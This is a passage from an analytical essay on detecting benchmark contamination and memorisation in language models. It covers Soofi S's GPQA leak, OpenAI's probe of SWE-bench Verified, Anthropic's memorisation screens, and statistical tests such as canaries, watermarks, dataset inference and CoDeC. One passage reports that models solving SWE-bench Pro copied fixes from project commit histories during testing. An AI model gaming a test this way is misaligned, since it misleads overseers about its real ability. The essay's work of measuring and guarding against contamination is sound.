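Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues dispute a conclusion they attribute to Liu and colleagues, among others, that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They argue that the texts such work treats as absent from the training data include near-duplicates of training text, which the model has in effect seen. They also argue that a memorisation claim is valid if the model gives the text a higher probability than it gives matched controls, regardless of the results of other procedures.

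Near-duplicates account for much of the 40%. This is a weaker criticism of Liu and colleagues than it appears, because they looked for near-duplicates themselves and reported finding them. They also say that membership and successful completion largely coincide, a milder view than the one Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reject. The two groups mostly disagree about what to call a slightly altered copy. For someone who wants to know whether a model has seen a text, counting near-duplicates as members is more useful.

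Near-duplicates can't explain the last 1%, at least at the five-edit tolerance that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used for *The Da Vinci Code*. A 50-token passage that shares no 5-gram with the training data differs by at least ten edits from any 50-token passage in that data. The remaining passages are therefore non-members by that standard, and the model completes them because they are predictable.

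The matched comparison can account for predictable text on average, since the controls should include some too. But it can't show that every individual hit is a member, and a predictable non-member, such as a list of months, is likely to cause a false claim. Anyone relying on a single hit should read the passage and ask whether a model could have guessed it.

The fine-tuning experiment is a harder case for the matched comparison. The guarantee assumes that a non-member under test is like the controls, but here someone singled out one news article and trained the model to reproduce it. Other recent articles would probably score far lower, so the test would classify the target as memorised and therefore a member, even though the training data contained no near-duplicate. Most people would accept that classification, because the model did learn the article from its training data. The result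 is therefore more a problem for the definition of membership than for recitation as evidence.

These experiments also show that a model can recite a passage after training on near-duplicates or even damaged copies. A failed test is therefore evidence, though usually weak, that the training data lacked those as well as exact copies. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model learned the same content from text worded differently.

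### Rephrased exam questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a German consortium of research institutes and companies released Soofi S, an open model with 31.6 billion weights. Its developers had accidentally trained it on rephrased questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, including its difficult subset, GPQA Diamond. They explain this in a revised version of their technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026).

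The questions were in a dataset called QA-base, which was supposed to contain English and German paraphrases of the training questions from 25 benchmarks. Benchmark makers often publish training questions separate from the test, which developers use to teach a model the format. Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 were also trained on data derived from benchmarks. But GPQA has no training questions. Its makers published the whole test as one file, which the Hugging Face platform labels "train" by default. The consortium's software selected files by that label and so included the test.

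The developers used QA-base in the final main phase of training, which covered about 6.6 trillion tokens, and set it to repeat ten times. If the dataset held one version of each GPQA question in each language, the model was trained on each question's content about 20 times. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data prepared for that phase. But the phase was roughly the last quarter of training, when the Hubble models memorised planted texts most strongly.

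Shortly after the release, outsiders read the published dataset and recognised the questions, and the developers confirmed it. Nobody found the questions by getting the model to recite them.

The developers had monitored the model's benchmark scores during training and seen nothing unusual. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 to 86 correct answers out of 198. The rise was gradual, with no jump when the contaminated data arrived. Over the same phase, the model gained 9.0 points on science and maths questions from MMLU and 18.3 on HumanEval. Droste and colleagues give no score for a version trained without the GPQA questions, so it is unclear how much of the 11-point rise came from contamination.

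A comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture as Soofi S, might have raised suspicion. Soofi S initially led that model by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). It led by only 1.1 points on the MMLU science and maths questions and was 0.2 points behind on the harder MMLU-Pro. But GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the margin of error on that gap is about 9.5 points either way, if the two models' scores are treated as independent. Soofi S also led by 15.4 points on a set of competition maths problems, so a large lead on one benchmark didn't prove that something was wrong.

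### Why the original wording may turn up nothing

The invented question "A star has twice the Sun's mass and the same radius. How much stronger is gravity at its surface?" could be paraphrased as "Compared with the Sun, how many times greater is surface gravity on a star of equal radius and double the mass?" The two have the same answer but share no three consecutive words, so a search of the training data for the original would miss the paraphrase. A German version would share even less. Some real paraphrases would be easier to find, because long chemical names and formulas tend to stay the same when a question is reworded.

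A memorisation test that uses the original question as its prompt has the same weakness. Training on the paraphrase mainly raises the probability of the paraphrase's exact word sequence. The model may know the answer very well and still not produce the question's original wording. A loss-based test could detect some effect if the two versions share enough vocabulary, but the effect would be weaker than for the paraphrase itself.

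The developers don't mention an extraction test in their disclosure, so we can only infer from how such tests work whether one would have failed on Soofi S. Training on one wording of a problem also doesn't always help a model with another. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on copies of MATH, for example, could solve almost none of the reworded problems. A larger model probably carries more over from one wording to another, but we can't tell how much from the Soofi S scores alone.

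After the discovery, the developers removed GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages for all the models they had compared. They say the rankings elsewhere in the report didn't change. The Decoder reports that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the model's results on test questions it had kept private. This is useful evidence about the model's general ability, though Ellamind is not independent.

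The developers also traced every part of QA-base to its source files and found that TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks had entered in the same way. They have since released a corrected dataset and now check each source against a list of approved files. This check would have kept GPQA out whatever its wording, because it depends on where the questions came from.

Their other new safeguard is to search the final training data for *n*-grams from their test questions. That should catch copied questions, but it could easily miss paraphrases and German translations like the ones that caused the problem.

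## SWE-bench Verified and the tasks whose answers were not reproduced

The developers of Soofi S could trace the leaked questions because they had the training data. OpenAI suspected that leading models had been trained on the answers to SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but it had no access to its competitors' data. It instead prompted the models to elicit anything they had memorised about the benchmark, and found signs of exposure in every model it tested. The tasks where a model showed no such signs are harder to interpret.

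SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks. Each began as a real bug report or feature request for one of 12 open-source Python projects, such as Django, a tool for building websites. A model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. Each task also includes the original fix by a human programmer, called the gold patch. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, and kept those they considered fair.

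In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers had examined 138 tasks that one OpenAI model often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned. Second, the benchmark was contaminated. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for certain tasks.

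### How OpenAI probed the models

OpenAI used one model, GPT-5, to question three others: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It did the following for each of the 500 tasks:

1. Give GPT-5 the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
2. Let GPT-5 question the target model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach after each reply. It could also write the opening words of the target's answer.
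3. After each turn, have a judge model assess how much new information about the task the reply contained, and label the contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. For strong cases, have another judge check that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

OpenAI staff then reviewed the strong examples they published, one for each model. The post doesn't give the number of strong cases, so readers can't tell whether a model revealed five fixes or 200.

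It also doesn't mention any non-member tasks. Suitable controls would be fixes that the same projects adopted after the models' training ended, with GPT-5 giving the same kinds of hints. Without them, the false-positive rate is unknown. There are reasons to think it isn't zero, since GPT-5 knew the answer while writing the questions and had many turns in which to elicit it. If a target model had a 5% chance of guessing a fix on each turn, it would have a 54% chance of guessing it at least once in 15 independent turns.

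The task description itself can contain the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review of SWE-bench by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that for 32.67% of successful patches, the solution was in the bug report or its comments. OpenAI's second judge should catch obvious leaks of this kind, but its reliability is also unknown.

### Could a model have guessed the fix?

One published example concerns Django's login code. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task ID, django__django-11451, and part of the description, which said that something "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". GPT-5.2 named the correct file, class and function. It also wrote the two lines the gold patch adds, which make the function stop if `username is None or password is None`.

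OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early. The real fix puts them after a step that looks for the username under another name, which a site might use if people log in with an email address. GPT-5.2 put them before that step, so its version would reject those logins. GPT-5.2 also described its answer as approximate.

The hint accounts for much of the match. It gave half of the condition and the purpose of the change, and stopping a function early when an input is missing is ordinary programming practice. A model with knowledge of Django's code could identify the function. The hint didn't include the check for a missing password, but a username and password are the obvious inputs for a login function to check.

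If a model that had never seen the fix would guess these lines one time in five, then by the odds rule the match raises the probability that the fix was in the tested model's training data from 50% to at most 83%. Nobody has measured how often such a model would guess them from this prompt.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain as a guess, but it is evidence that Claude had seen the code from before the fix, not the fix itself. GPT-5 asked about a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code almost exactly. The gold patch deletes these lines, which were in Astropy's public code before the fix, so Claude could have learned them from an old copy without seeing the answer. GPT-5's question had already revealed that the fix stopped an automatic conversion. A model working on the task could also read these lines in the files it receives.

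Gemini gave the most convincing answer. The prompt contained only a task ID, django__django-11099, and a request for the description and gold patch. Gemini replied that Django's username check wrongly allowed a line break at the end of a name. It then gave the correct file and line numbers, along with the old and new patterns for both versions of the check. The change is a standard one, replacing `$` with `\Z`, but a model would be very unlikely to guess this bug from the ID alone, so Gemini had almost certainly seen the fix.

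### The project's code and the benchmark

Even Gemini's answer doesn't show that Google trained on the benchmark. A SWE-bench ID consists of the project's name and the number of the pull request, the page on GitHub where a programmer proposed the fix. Gemini could therefore have learned from GitHub which fix the number refers to. Once adopted, a fix also appears in later versions of the project's code and often in its release notes.

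OpenAI first suspected contamination because of knowledge of this kind. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. This information apparently came from training material about later versions of Django. Deleting every copy of the benchmark from the training data could still leave it in.

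Customers want coding models to know Django well. But the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet, and a model that knows later versions of Django has an advantage that it won't have with a new bug.

One way to look for exposure to the benchmark itself is to compare its tasks with similar code from outside it. *Cross-Context Verification* reports that Liang and colleagues (2025) found models could recall file paths up to 76% of the time for Verified, and up to 53% for files outside the benchmark. The second figure measures how often a model can name the right file without help from the benchmark. The gap could come from training on the benchmark, but if the outside files came from less famous projects, it could also arise because the models had seen less of those projects' code.

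Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much models depend on recognising a project. They rewrote the bug reports, reordered and rewrote parts of the code, and renamed files and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The programs still worked the same way and had the same bugs. The table shows the share of Verified tasks that each model solved. The researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

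| Model | Original project | Disguised project |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Rewriting the bug reports alone made little or no difference, while changing the names alone had the largest effect of any single change. This suggests that the models depended more on familiarity with the projects than on the benchmark's wording. But unhelpful names can make code harder for anyone to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks from after its release, and it solved 17.27% both with and without the disguise.

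That check also gave a null result, but it is fairly weak evidence because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. If the disguise had lowered its score in the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and random variation could easily hide a difference that small.

### The tasks with no reproduced answer

A reproduced fix is evidence that the model has seen that fix. It also makes it more likely that the model has seen the others, because they come from the same sources. Training data that includes Django's code and release notes probably includes information about most of the Django tasks, and training data that includes the benchmark file covers all 500 tasks. The model could instead have seen a single fix quoted in a blog post, but that becomes less plausible as it reproduces fixes from more tasks and projects.

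Chen and colleagues counted the tasks that showed leakage, which OpenAI's post does not do. In their experiment, human experts revealed each bug report a little at a time, starting with the task ID and a broad description, and checked whether the model supplied details it had not received. For every model, they found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the Verified tasks, and recall of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which a model familiar with the project might guess. The experiment also lacked control tasks known to be absent from the training data, so both figures could be too high.

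It is tempting to remove the 18% and treat the rest as clean. Let *c* be the share of tasks whose fixes were in the training data, and *h* the share that the probe detects. If the probe has no false positives, removing the detected tasks leaves

$$\text{share of remaining tasks that are contaminated} = \frac{c-h}{1-h}$$

With *h* at 18%, removing the reproduced tasks lowers the contaminated share, *c*, from 50% to 39%, or from 90% to 88%. If all the fixes were in the training data, removal does not lower the share. The remaining tasks are all clean only if *c* equals *h*, meaning the probe detected every contaminated task.

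For 12 well-known public projects, *c* is probably much nearer 100% than 18%. The undetected tasks may still have raised the score by less than the detected ones, since a model that can recite a fix has a clear advantage. But a model can benefit from having seen a fix without being able to recite it. GPT-5.2, for example, needed only to remember that `edit_only` existed. In earlier experiments, deliberate contamination also raised models' scores while leaving hardly any trace that tests could find.

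*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that leaderboards publish their leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would be useful, but a subset may count as "cleaner" after a change as small as the one from 90% to 88%. Removing tasks can also change the benchmark's difficulty, so a stable score afterwards doesn't prove that contamination had no effect.

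### What OpenAI found on SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers instead report SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) calls the benchmark contamination-resistant and describes its code as unseen by models. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, usually with larger fixes than those in Verified, and others from start-ups' private code.

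OpenAI ran its contamination probe on SWE-bench Pro and found some cases, but describes them as much rarer and less serious than those on Verified. No model produced a complete gold patch word for word. OpenAI again gives no counts.

The comparison's one strength is that OpenAI knew the probe could work, because it had detected memorised fixes in Verified. If models had memorised Pro's fixes to the same extent, the probe should have found more partial recall, such as the names of new functions. The result supports OpenAI's modest conclusion that Pro seems to suffer less from contamination.

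The lack of complete patches adds little to this, because Pro's patches are usually longer. If a model had a 98% chance of getting each token right, it would reproduce a 30-token patch in 55% of attempts, but a 1,000-token patch in only about two in a billion. The Verified tasks are therefore a poor positive control for this part of the test. To measure how often the probe misses fixes that were in the training data, OpenAI would need to test it on fixes that were certainly in the data and were as long as Pro's.

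The result will also go out of date quickly. Pro's public tasks are on the web, so developers may train later models on them. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models must account for some of that rise, but a probe of older models can't rule out that contamination contributed. In April 2026, Anthropic described Pro as having no public leakage of the correct answers. By June, it had changed this to "reduced" leakage.

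OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. It screened the tasks automatically and had five engineers review each flagged one. Some tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, found that weak tests were the most common fault. Neither finding shows that models had seen the answers, but a benchmark with little contamination is still unreliable if its tests are wrong.

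Some models had also copied answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because models found solutions in the projects' commit histories, the records of past and later changes to the code. A probe for memorised answers can't detect this, because a model can look up a fix that was never in its training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says the research group guards against this on the older benchmark by deleting the later history and blocking internet access.

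Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems, but developers were still publishing Pro scores in November 2026, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) takes roughly this approach with 100 tasks and keeps 76 private to limit contamination.

### How Anthropic screened its own scores

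Anthropic continued to report scores on Verified and used a different method to look for memorised answers. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a screen of the patches that Anthropic's models wrote while solving the tasks. A version of Claude compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model had memorised the answer. It gave weight to distinctive comments and to identical code where a programmer had other good options, and it had instructions to ignore similarities that any competent solution would have. A separate rule flagged patches that copied long parts of the gold patch's comments.

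If any model's attempt at a task reached the threshold, Anthropic removed that task for every model. At the main threshold of 0.7, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of the Verified, Pro and Multilingual benchmarks (Multilingual covers nine programming languages). Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Lead after a 3.5-point reduction |
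|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | 20.9 points |

Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed roughly the same when Anthropic removed the flagged tasks, while the older models' rates rose. The flagged tasks were therefore unusually hard for the older models. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised the answers to some of them, but concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the new model's improvement, noting that its lead remained at every threshold Anthropic tried.

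The screen deals with ordinary coding conventions more directly than OpenAI's probe does, but it probably misses more of the effects of exposure. A model that remembers the idea of a fix but writes its own version can pass unflagged. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this, because every threshold uses the same comparison with the gold patch. Anthropic doesn't report how often the screen detects fixes that were certainly in the training data.

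The evidence for Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is better than the evidence for its score of 93.9%. If undetected exposure helped both models equally, it wouldn't affect the lead. Mythos Preview may have benefited more, but Anthropic says the model also improved on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data. Those results are more convincing evidence for the lead than the screen is.

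The score itself looks suspicious beside OpenAI's audit, which found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score no more than 83.6%. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks in an average run, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82. Prior knowledge of the fixes would produce this result, but the model may instead have been good at guessing what the hidden tests required, and OpenAI describes some of these tasks as extremely difficult rather than impossible.

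*SWE Atlas* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a newer set of coding tasks. Successful patches by leading models had little similarity to the gold patches. The paper treats this as evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but says it doesn't prove the absence of contamination.

Developers don't always publish enough for others to check their memorisation screens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a Pro score of 64.3%, it said the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without the flagged tasks. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* points out that Anthropic published neither the list of those tasks nor the score without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, reports that Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro, but refers readers to the April results for Mythos Preview for its memorisation screen. Those results can't show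 which answers Mythos 5 had memorised, because the newer model may have trained on different data and may retain more of it.

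## What evidence can establish contamination or absence

OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified had no control tasks, so its false-positive rate is unknown. Some other methods have a known false-positive rate, which makes their positive results much better evidence of contamination. Hardly any methods have a known miss rate, so evidence of absence has to come mainly from dates and records rather than the model's behaviour.

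### The order of a published file

A benchmark file lists its questions in some order, which usually means nothing. A model that never trained on the file has no reason to prefer that order, but a model that did may have learned which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turn this into a test:

1. Join the questions in their published order and calculate the probability that the model gives the whole sequence.
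2. Shuffle the questions *m* times and do the same for each shuffled version.
3. Calculate a *p*-value from the number of shuffles that the model finds more probable than the published order:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles more probable than the published order}}{m+1}$$

If the published order is random and the model never trained on the file, that order is equally likely to land at any rank among the shuffles, which limits false positives as in the conformal test. Unlike in that test, the controls contain the same questions as the file, so they can't differ from it in difficulty or topic.

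A *p*-value of one in a million would need about a million shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the file into 50 blocks, compare the published order of each block with the average of about 50 shuffles, and test whether the difference is above zero overall. This version has only an approximate guarantee, but its *p*-values can be extremely small.

The researchers tried the method on a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on about 20 billion tokens that included ten planted test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, it could detect sets that appeared as few as two times, and the researchers put the threshold for detection at around four copies.

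Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on up to eight benchmarks and found almost no evidence of contamination. The lowest *p*-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, and 31 independent tests would produce at least one value that low by chance about 3% of the time. They conclude that the models were unlikely to have seen most of the test sets more than two to ten times. This conclusion rests on positive controls, which most conclusions from null results lack. But Meta trained Llama 2, one of the four models, on about 2 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as the control model. A test set that appeared ten times in the control model's corpus would have to appear about a thousand times in Llama 2's to be equally frequent, though a larger model needs fewer copies to memorise it.

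The test requires the model's probabilities and a dataset whose order is arbitrary. It flagged a model for 14 of MMLU's files that the model couldn't have trained on, probably because the questions were in a meaningful order. It also detects only training on the file as published. If a developer shuffles the questions, or trains on paraphrases as the makers of Soofi S did with GPQA, the model can't learn the published order.

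### Why most membership tests have no fair control

The order test creates its own controls by shuffling, but this doesn't work for a novel, because its chapters aren't equally plausible in any order. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that for most texts no fair control exists. They focus on training data proofs, meaning evidence that would convince a third party such as a judge. To show that a model's behaviour on a text is suspicious, an author has to know how the model would have behaved if the developer had trained it without that text, and nobody outside the company can retrain a commercial model to find out.

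Researchers use other texts as a substitute, and Zhang and colleagues object to each kind. Texts written after the model's training ended, like the 2024 Wikipedia controls, may be harder to predict just because they cover newer events. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they can only support a claim about that short period. The developer may also have collected the source a year before the cutoff, so none of the texts assumed to be in the training data were actually there.

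A third substitute is an author's unpublished drafts. Final versions tend to be more polished than drafts, and publishing a text also changes the content of other web pages. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that included Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews and fan pages, but not on the novels, would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version than to the "Leo Osborne" one.

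They accept three designs. In one, the owner inserts a random marker, or canary, into the text before publishing it. If the owner drew the marker from a set 𝒳 of equally likely ones and the model never trained on it, then

$$\Pr(\text{the true marker ranks among the model's top } k) \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

A newspaper can hide a random nine-digit number in an article and later check whether a model gives that number a higher probability than any of the other 999,999,999. The chance of falsely accusing a model that never trained on the article is one in a billion. The owner of a text can also use a random key to add a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the wording.

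The third accepted design is extraction. Zhang and colleagues estimate its false-positive rate as roughly |𝒫|/|𝒰|, where 𝒫 is the set of prompts the tester tried and 𝒰 is the set of plausible outputs. A match on a long, distinctive passage is convincing even after thousands of prompts, because the passage has so many plausible alternatives. A match on a two-line bug fix is weaker evidence because there are few plausible alternatives, which is why the Django example from OpenAI's probe was so hard to interpret.

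This argument is strongest for texts that already exist. Someone creating a new benchmark can avoid the problem by writing twice as many questions as needed, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private as controls. People may then quote and discuss the published questions online, and a model could learn them from those pages. This would be a false positive for an author who claims that a company copied a particular file. A benchmark maker has less reason to care, because a question learned from a forum inflates the score just as much.

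### Random markers in practice

The best-known marker is a long random string that the makers of BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests from 2022, added to their files. They asked developers to filter out any page that contained it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this works only if developers know about the string and choose to filter for it.

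*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro can reliably output the string, and infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. A model has practically no chance of guessing the string, so the training data almost certainly included a page containing it, but that page may not have contained any test questions. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 can output the string too, and that it also appears in blog posts about evaluations and inside the markers of other benchmarks. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter on the string. A commenter on the post with direct knowledge of Gemini says that Google instead removes text containing benchmark questions, whether or not the string is there. The post's author considers this weaker than filtering on the string, since it could let in pages that discuss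 a benchmark without quoting it.

A model's failure to produce a benchmark's marker string is also hard to interpret. The developer may have removed every page containing the string, as the benchmark makers asked, but still trained the model on copies of the questions reposted without it.

If each part of a benchmark had its own marker, a marker in a model's output would identify which part the model had seen. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses the same marker in its public and private parts. The argument is that if a developer never had access to the public repository, a model that outputs the marker must have seen the private part. But it is hard to show that a developer never crawled a public web page.

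*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) protects ordinary documents by inserting a random marker and later comparing it with random markers that nobody used. A model memorises such a marker only if it appears identically in many documents, and this repetition makes it easy to filter out. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) therefore plants invented facts in natural-sounding prose. The owner can later ask a chatbot about an invented fact and check whether it picks the planted answer over alternatives, without needing the model's probabilities.

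In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), a content owner makes several reworded versions of each text, each with a different watermark, then publishes one and keeps the others private. A model that consistently gives the published versions a higher probability has probably trained on them. The method gave statistically significant results for paper abstracts and blog articles. However, rewording can change a benchmark. In one setting of *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), a small Llama model scored 38% on the original questions and 42% on the reworded ones.

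These methods require action before publication, so they can't help the owner of a book that came out in 2010. They also control false positives but not misses. For example, the Hubble models failed to produce planted identifiers when the prompt gave too little context.

### Dataset inference

For existing datasets, testers usually combine weak signals from many texts. In dataset inference, they calculate several membership scores for texts in the suspect dataset and in a comparison set that the model was not trained on. They train a simple classifier to weigh the scores, then run a statistical test on texts not used to train the classifier to see whether the suspect set scores higher for membership. A newer version, post-hoc dataset inference, uses another model to write the comparison texts.

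*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested both methods and a third method, CoDeC, on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 outcomes were correct. Ordinary dataset inference worked well when the comparison set was a random sample from the same source. On Pythia models, it flagged 12 of 16 sets from the training data and none of the 16 held-out sets. All four misses came from the same source, a sample of web pages, so testing more model sizes added little information.

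The method failed when the researchers used a benchmark's test questions as the comparison set for its training questions. They knew that OLMo 2's developers had used the training questions from GSM8K but not those from MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The table shows how many times each method flagged a set across three sizes of OLMo 2.

| Method | GSM8K training questions (seen) | GSM8K test questions (unseen) | MMLU and DROP training questions (unseen) | MMLU and DROP test questions (unseen) |
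|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 1 of 3 | not run | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| CoDeC | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Dataset inference flagged every set of training questions, whether or not the model had seen it. It was probably detecting differences in difficulty or style between the training and test questions. On these results, a flag on a set of training questions wouldn't change the odds that the model had seen it. Post-hoc dataset inference had the highest accuracy, but mainly because it flagged almost nothing and the model hadn't seen most of the sets.

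Misses were common too. Dataset inference failed to flag the training questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, on any of the seven medical models that Zarzecki and colleagues counted as trained on them. Yet when it didn't flag GSM8K on Google's Gemma 3 models, whose training data is secret, they inferred that Google had probably not trained those models on GSM8K's training questions. Gemma 3's low CoDeC scores give that conclusion some support, but nobody has measured how often either method misses GSM8K on a model like Gemma.

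### CoDeC

CoDeC needs neither recitation nor a comparison set. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the fact that showing a model an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps it predict the next one, by revealing the format and vocabulary. If the model trained on the dataset, the example offers little that is new and may disrupt what the model has memorised. For each text *x*, the tester measures the average log-probability per token, first alone and then after another text from the same dataset. The score is the share of the *N* texts for which the extra example made things worse:

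$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{logprob}(x_i \mid \text{example}) < \text{logprob}(x_i)\bigr]$$

Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for the loss. The CoDeC figure is for whole datasets, which are easier to classify than single texts. The unseen datasets were also newer benchmarks, news and websites, while many of the seen ones were large sections of a training corpus, so the two groups differed in more than whether the model had trained on them. Better evidence is that when the researchers fine-tuned models on a chosen dataset, the CoDeC score rose above 90% every time.

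After a model was fine-tuned on some MMLU questions, though, its CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions it had never been trained on. CoDeC seems to measure how familiar a model is with a type of text. Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data. A developer who legitimately trained a model on a benchmark's training questions could also get a high score for the test questions.

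Zawalski and colleagues suggest treating CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning of contamination, and note that unseen datasets can reach 60%. Low scores are not reliable evidence of absence either. On OLMo 2, scores fell as the models got larger, and CoDeC failed to detect the GSM8K training questions on the two larger models. Zawalski and colleagues interpret the very low scores of the largest recent models as a sign that larger models generalise more and memorise less, but the scores could also mean that the method is less sensitive on large models.

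### How much contamination a null result could miss

A tester can work out in advance how much contamination a test would be able to detect. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, consider a benchmark in which the model has seen an unknown share α of the questions. Let *e* be the distance between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. With *m* questions and a 5% false-positive rate, the smallest share that a test will detect 80% of the time is about

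$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

The Hubble experiments, for example, measured how well the loss test separated training passages from unseen ones in little-read books, using a model with 8 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies of each seen item | *e* | Smallest detectable share, 500 items | Smallest detectable share, 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 80% | 25% |
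| 4 | 0.20 | 56% | 18% |
| 16 | 0.88 | 13% | 4% |

If each leaked question appeared once in the training data, a model could have seen well over half of a 500-question benchmark and the test could still return a null result. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes far more than 500 matched controls. With exactly 500 controls, the test wouldn't reliably detect contamination even if the model had seen every question.

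Shihab and colleagues found that the separation measured on controls predicted a test's later performance fairly well, but the simple formula was unreliable for small numbers of questions and failed in all nine settings where they checked it properly. The table is therefore a rough guide, and they recommend simulating the actual test instead. They also derived a guaranteed lower limit on the share of contaminated questions, but at realistic sizes the limit was too low to be useful. No lower limit can establish absence, because a limit of zero is compatible with any amount of contamination.

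If seen and unseen questions produce the same behaviour, *e* is zero and no number of questions is enough.

### Text written after training

The simplest evidence of absence is that a text didn't exist when the developer trained the model. This evidence is strongest for open-weight models. If someone downloaded the weights in March, a story written in April can't have been in the training data.

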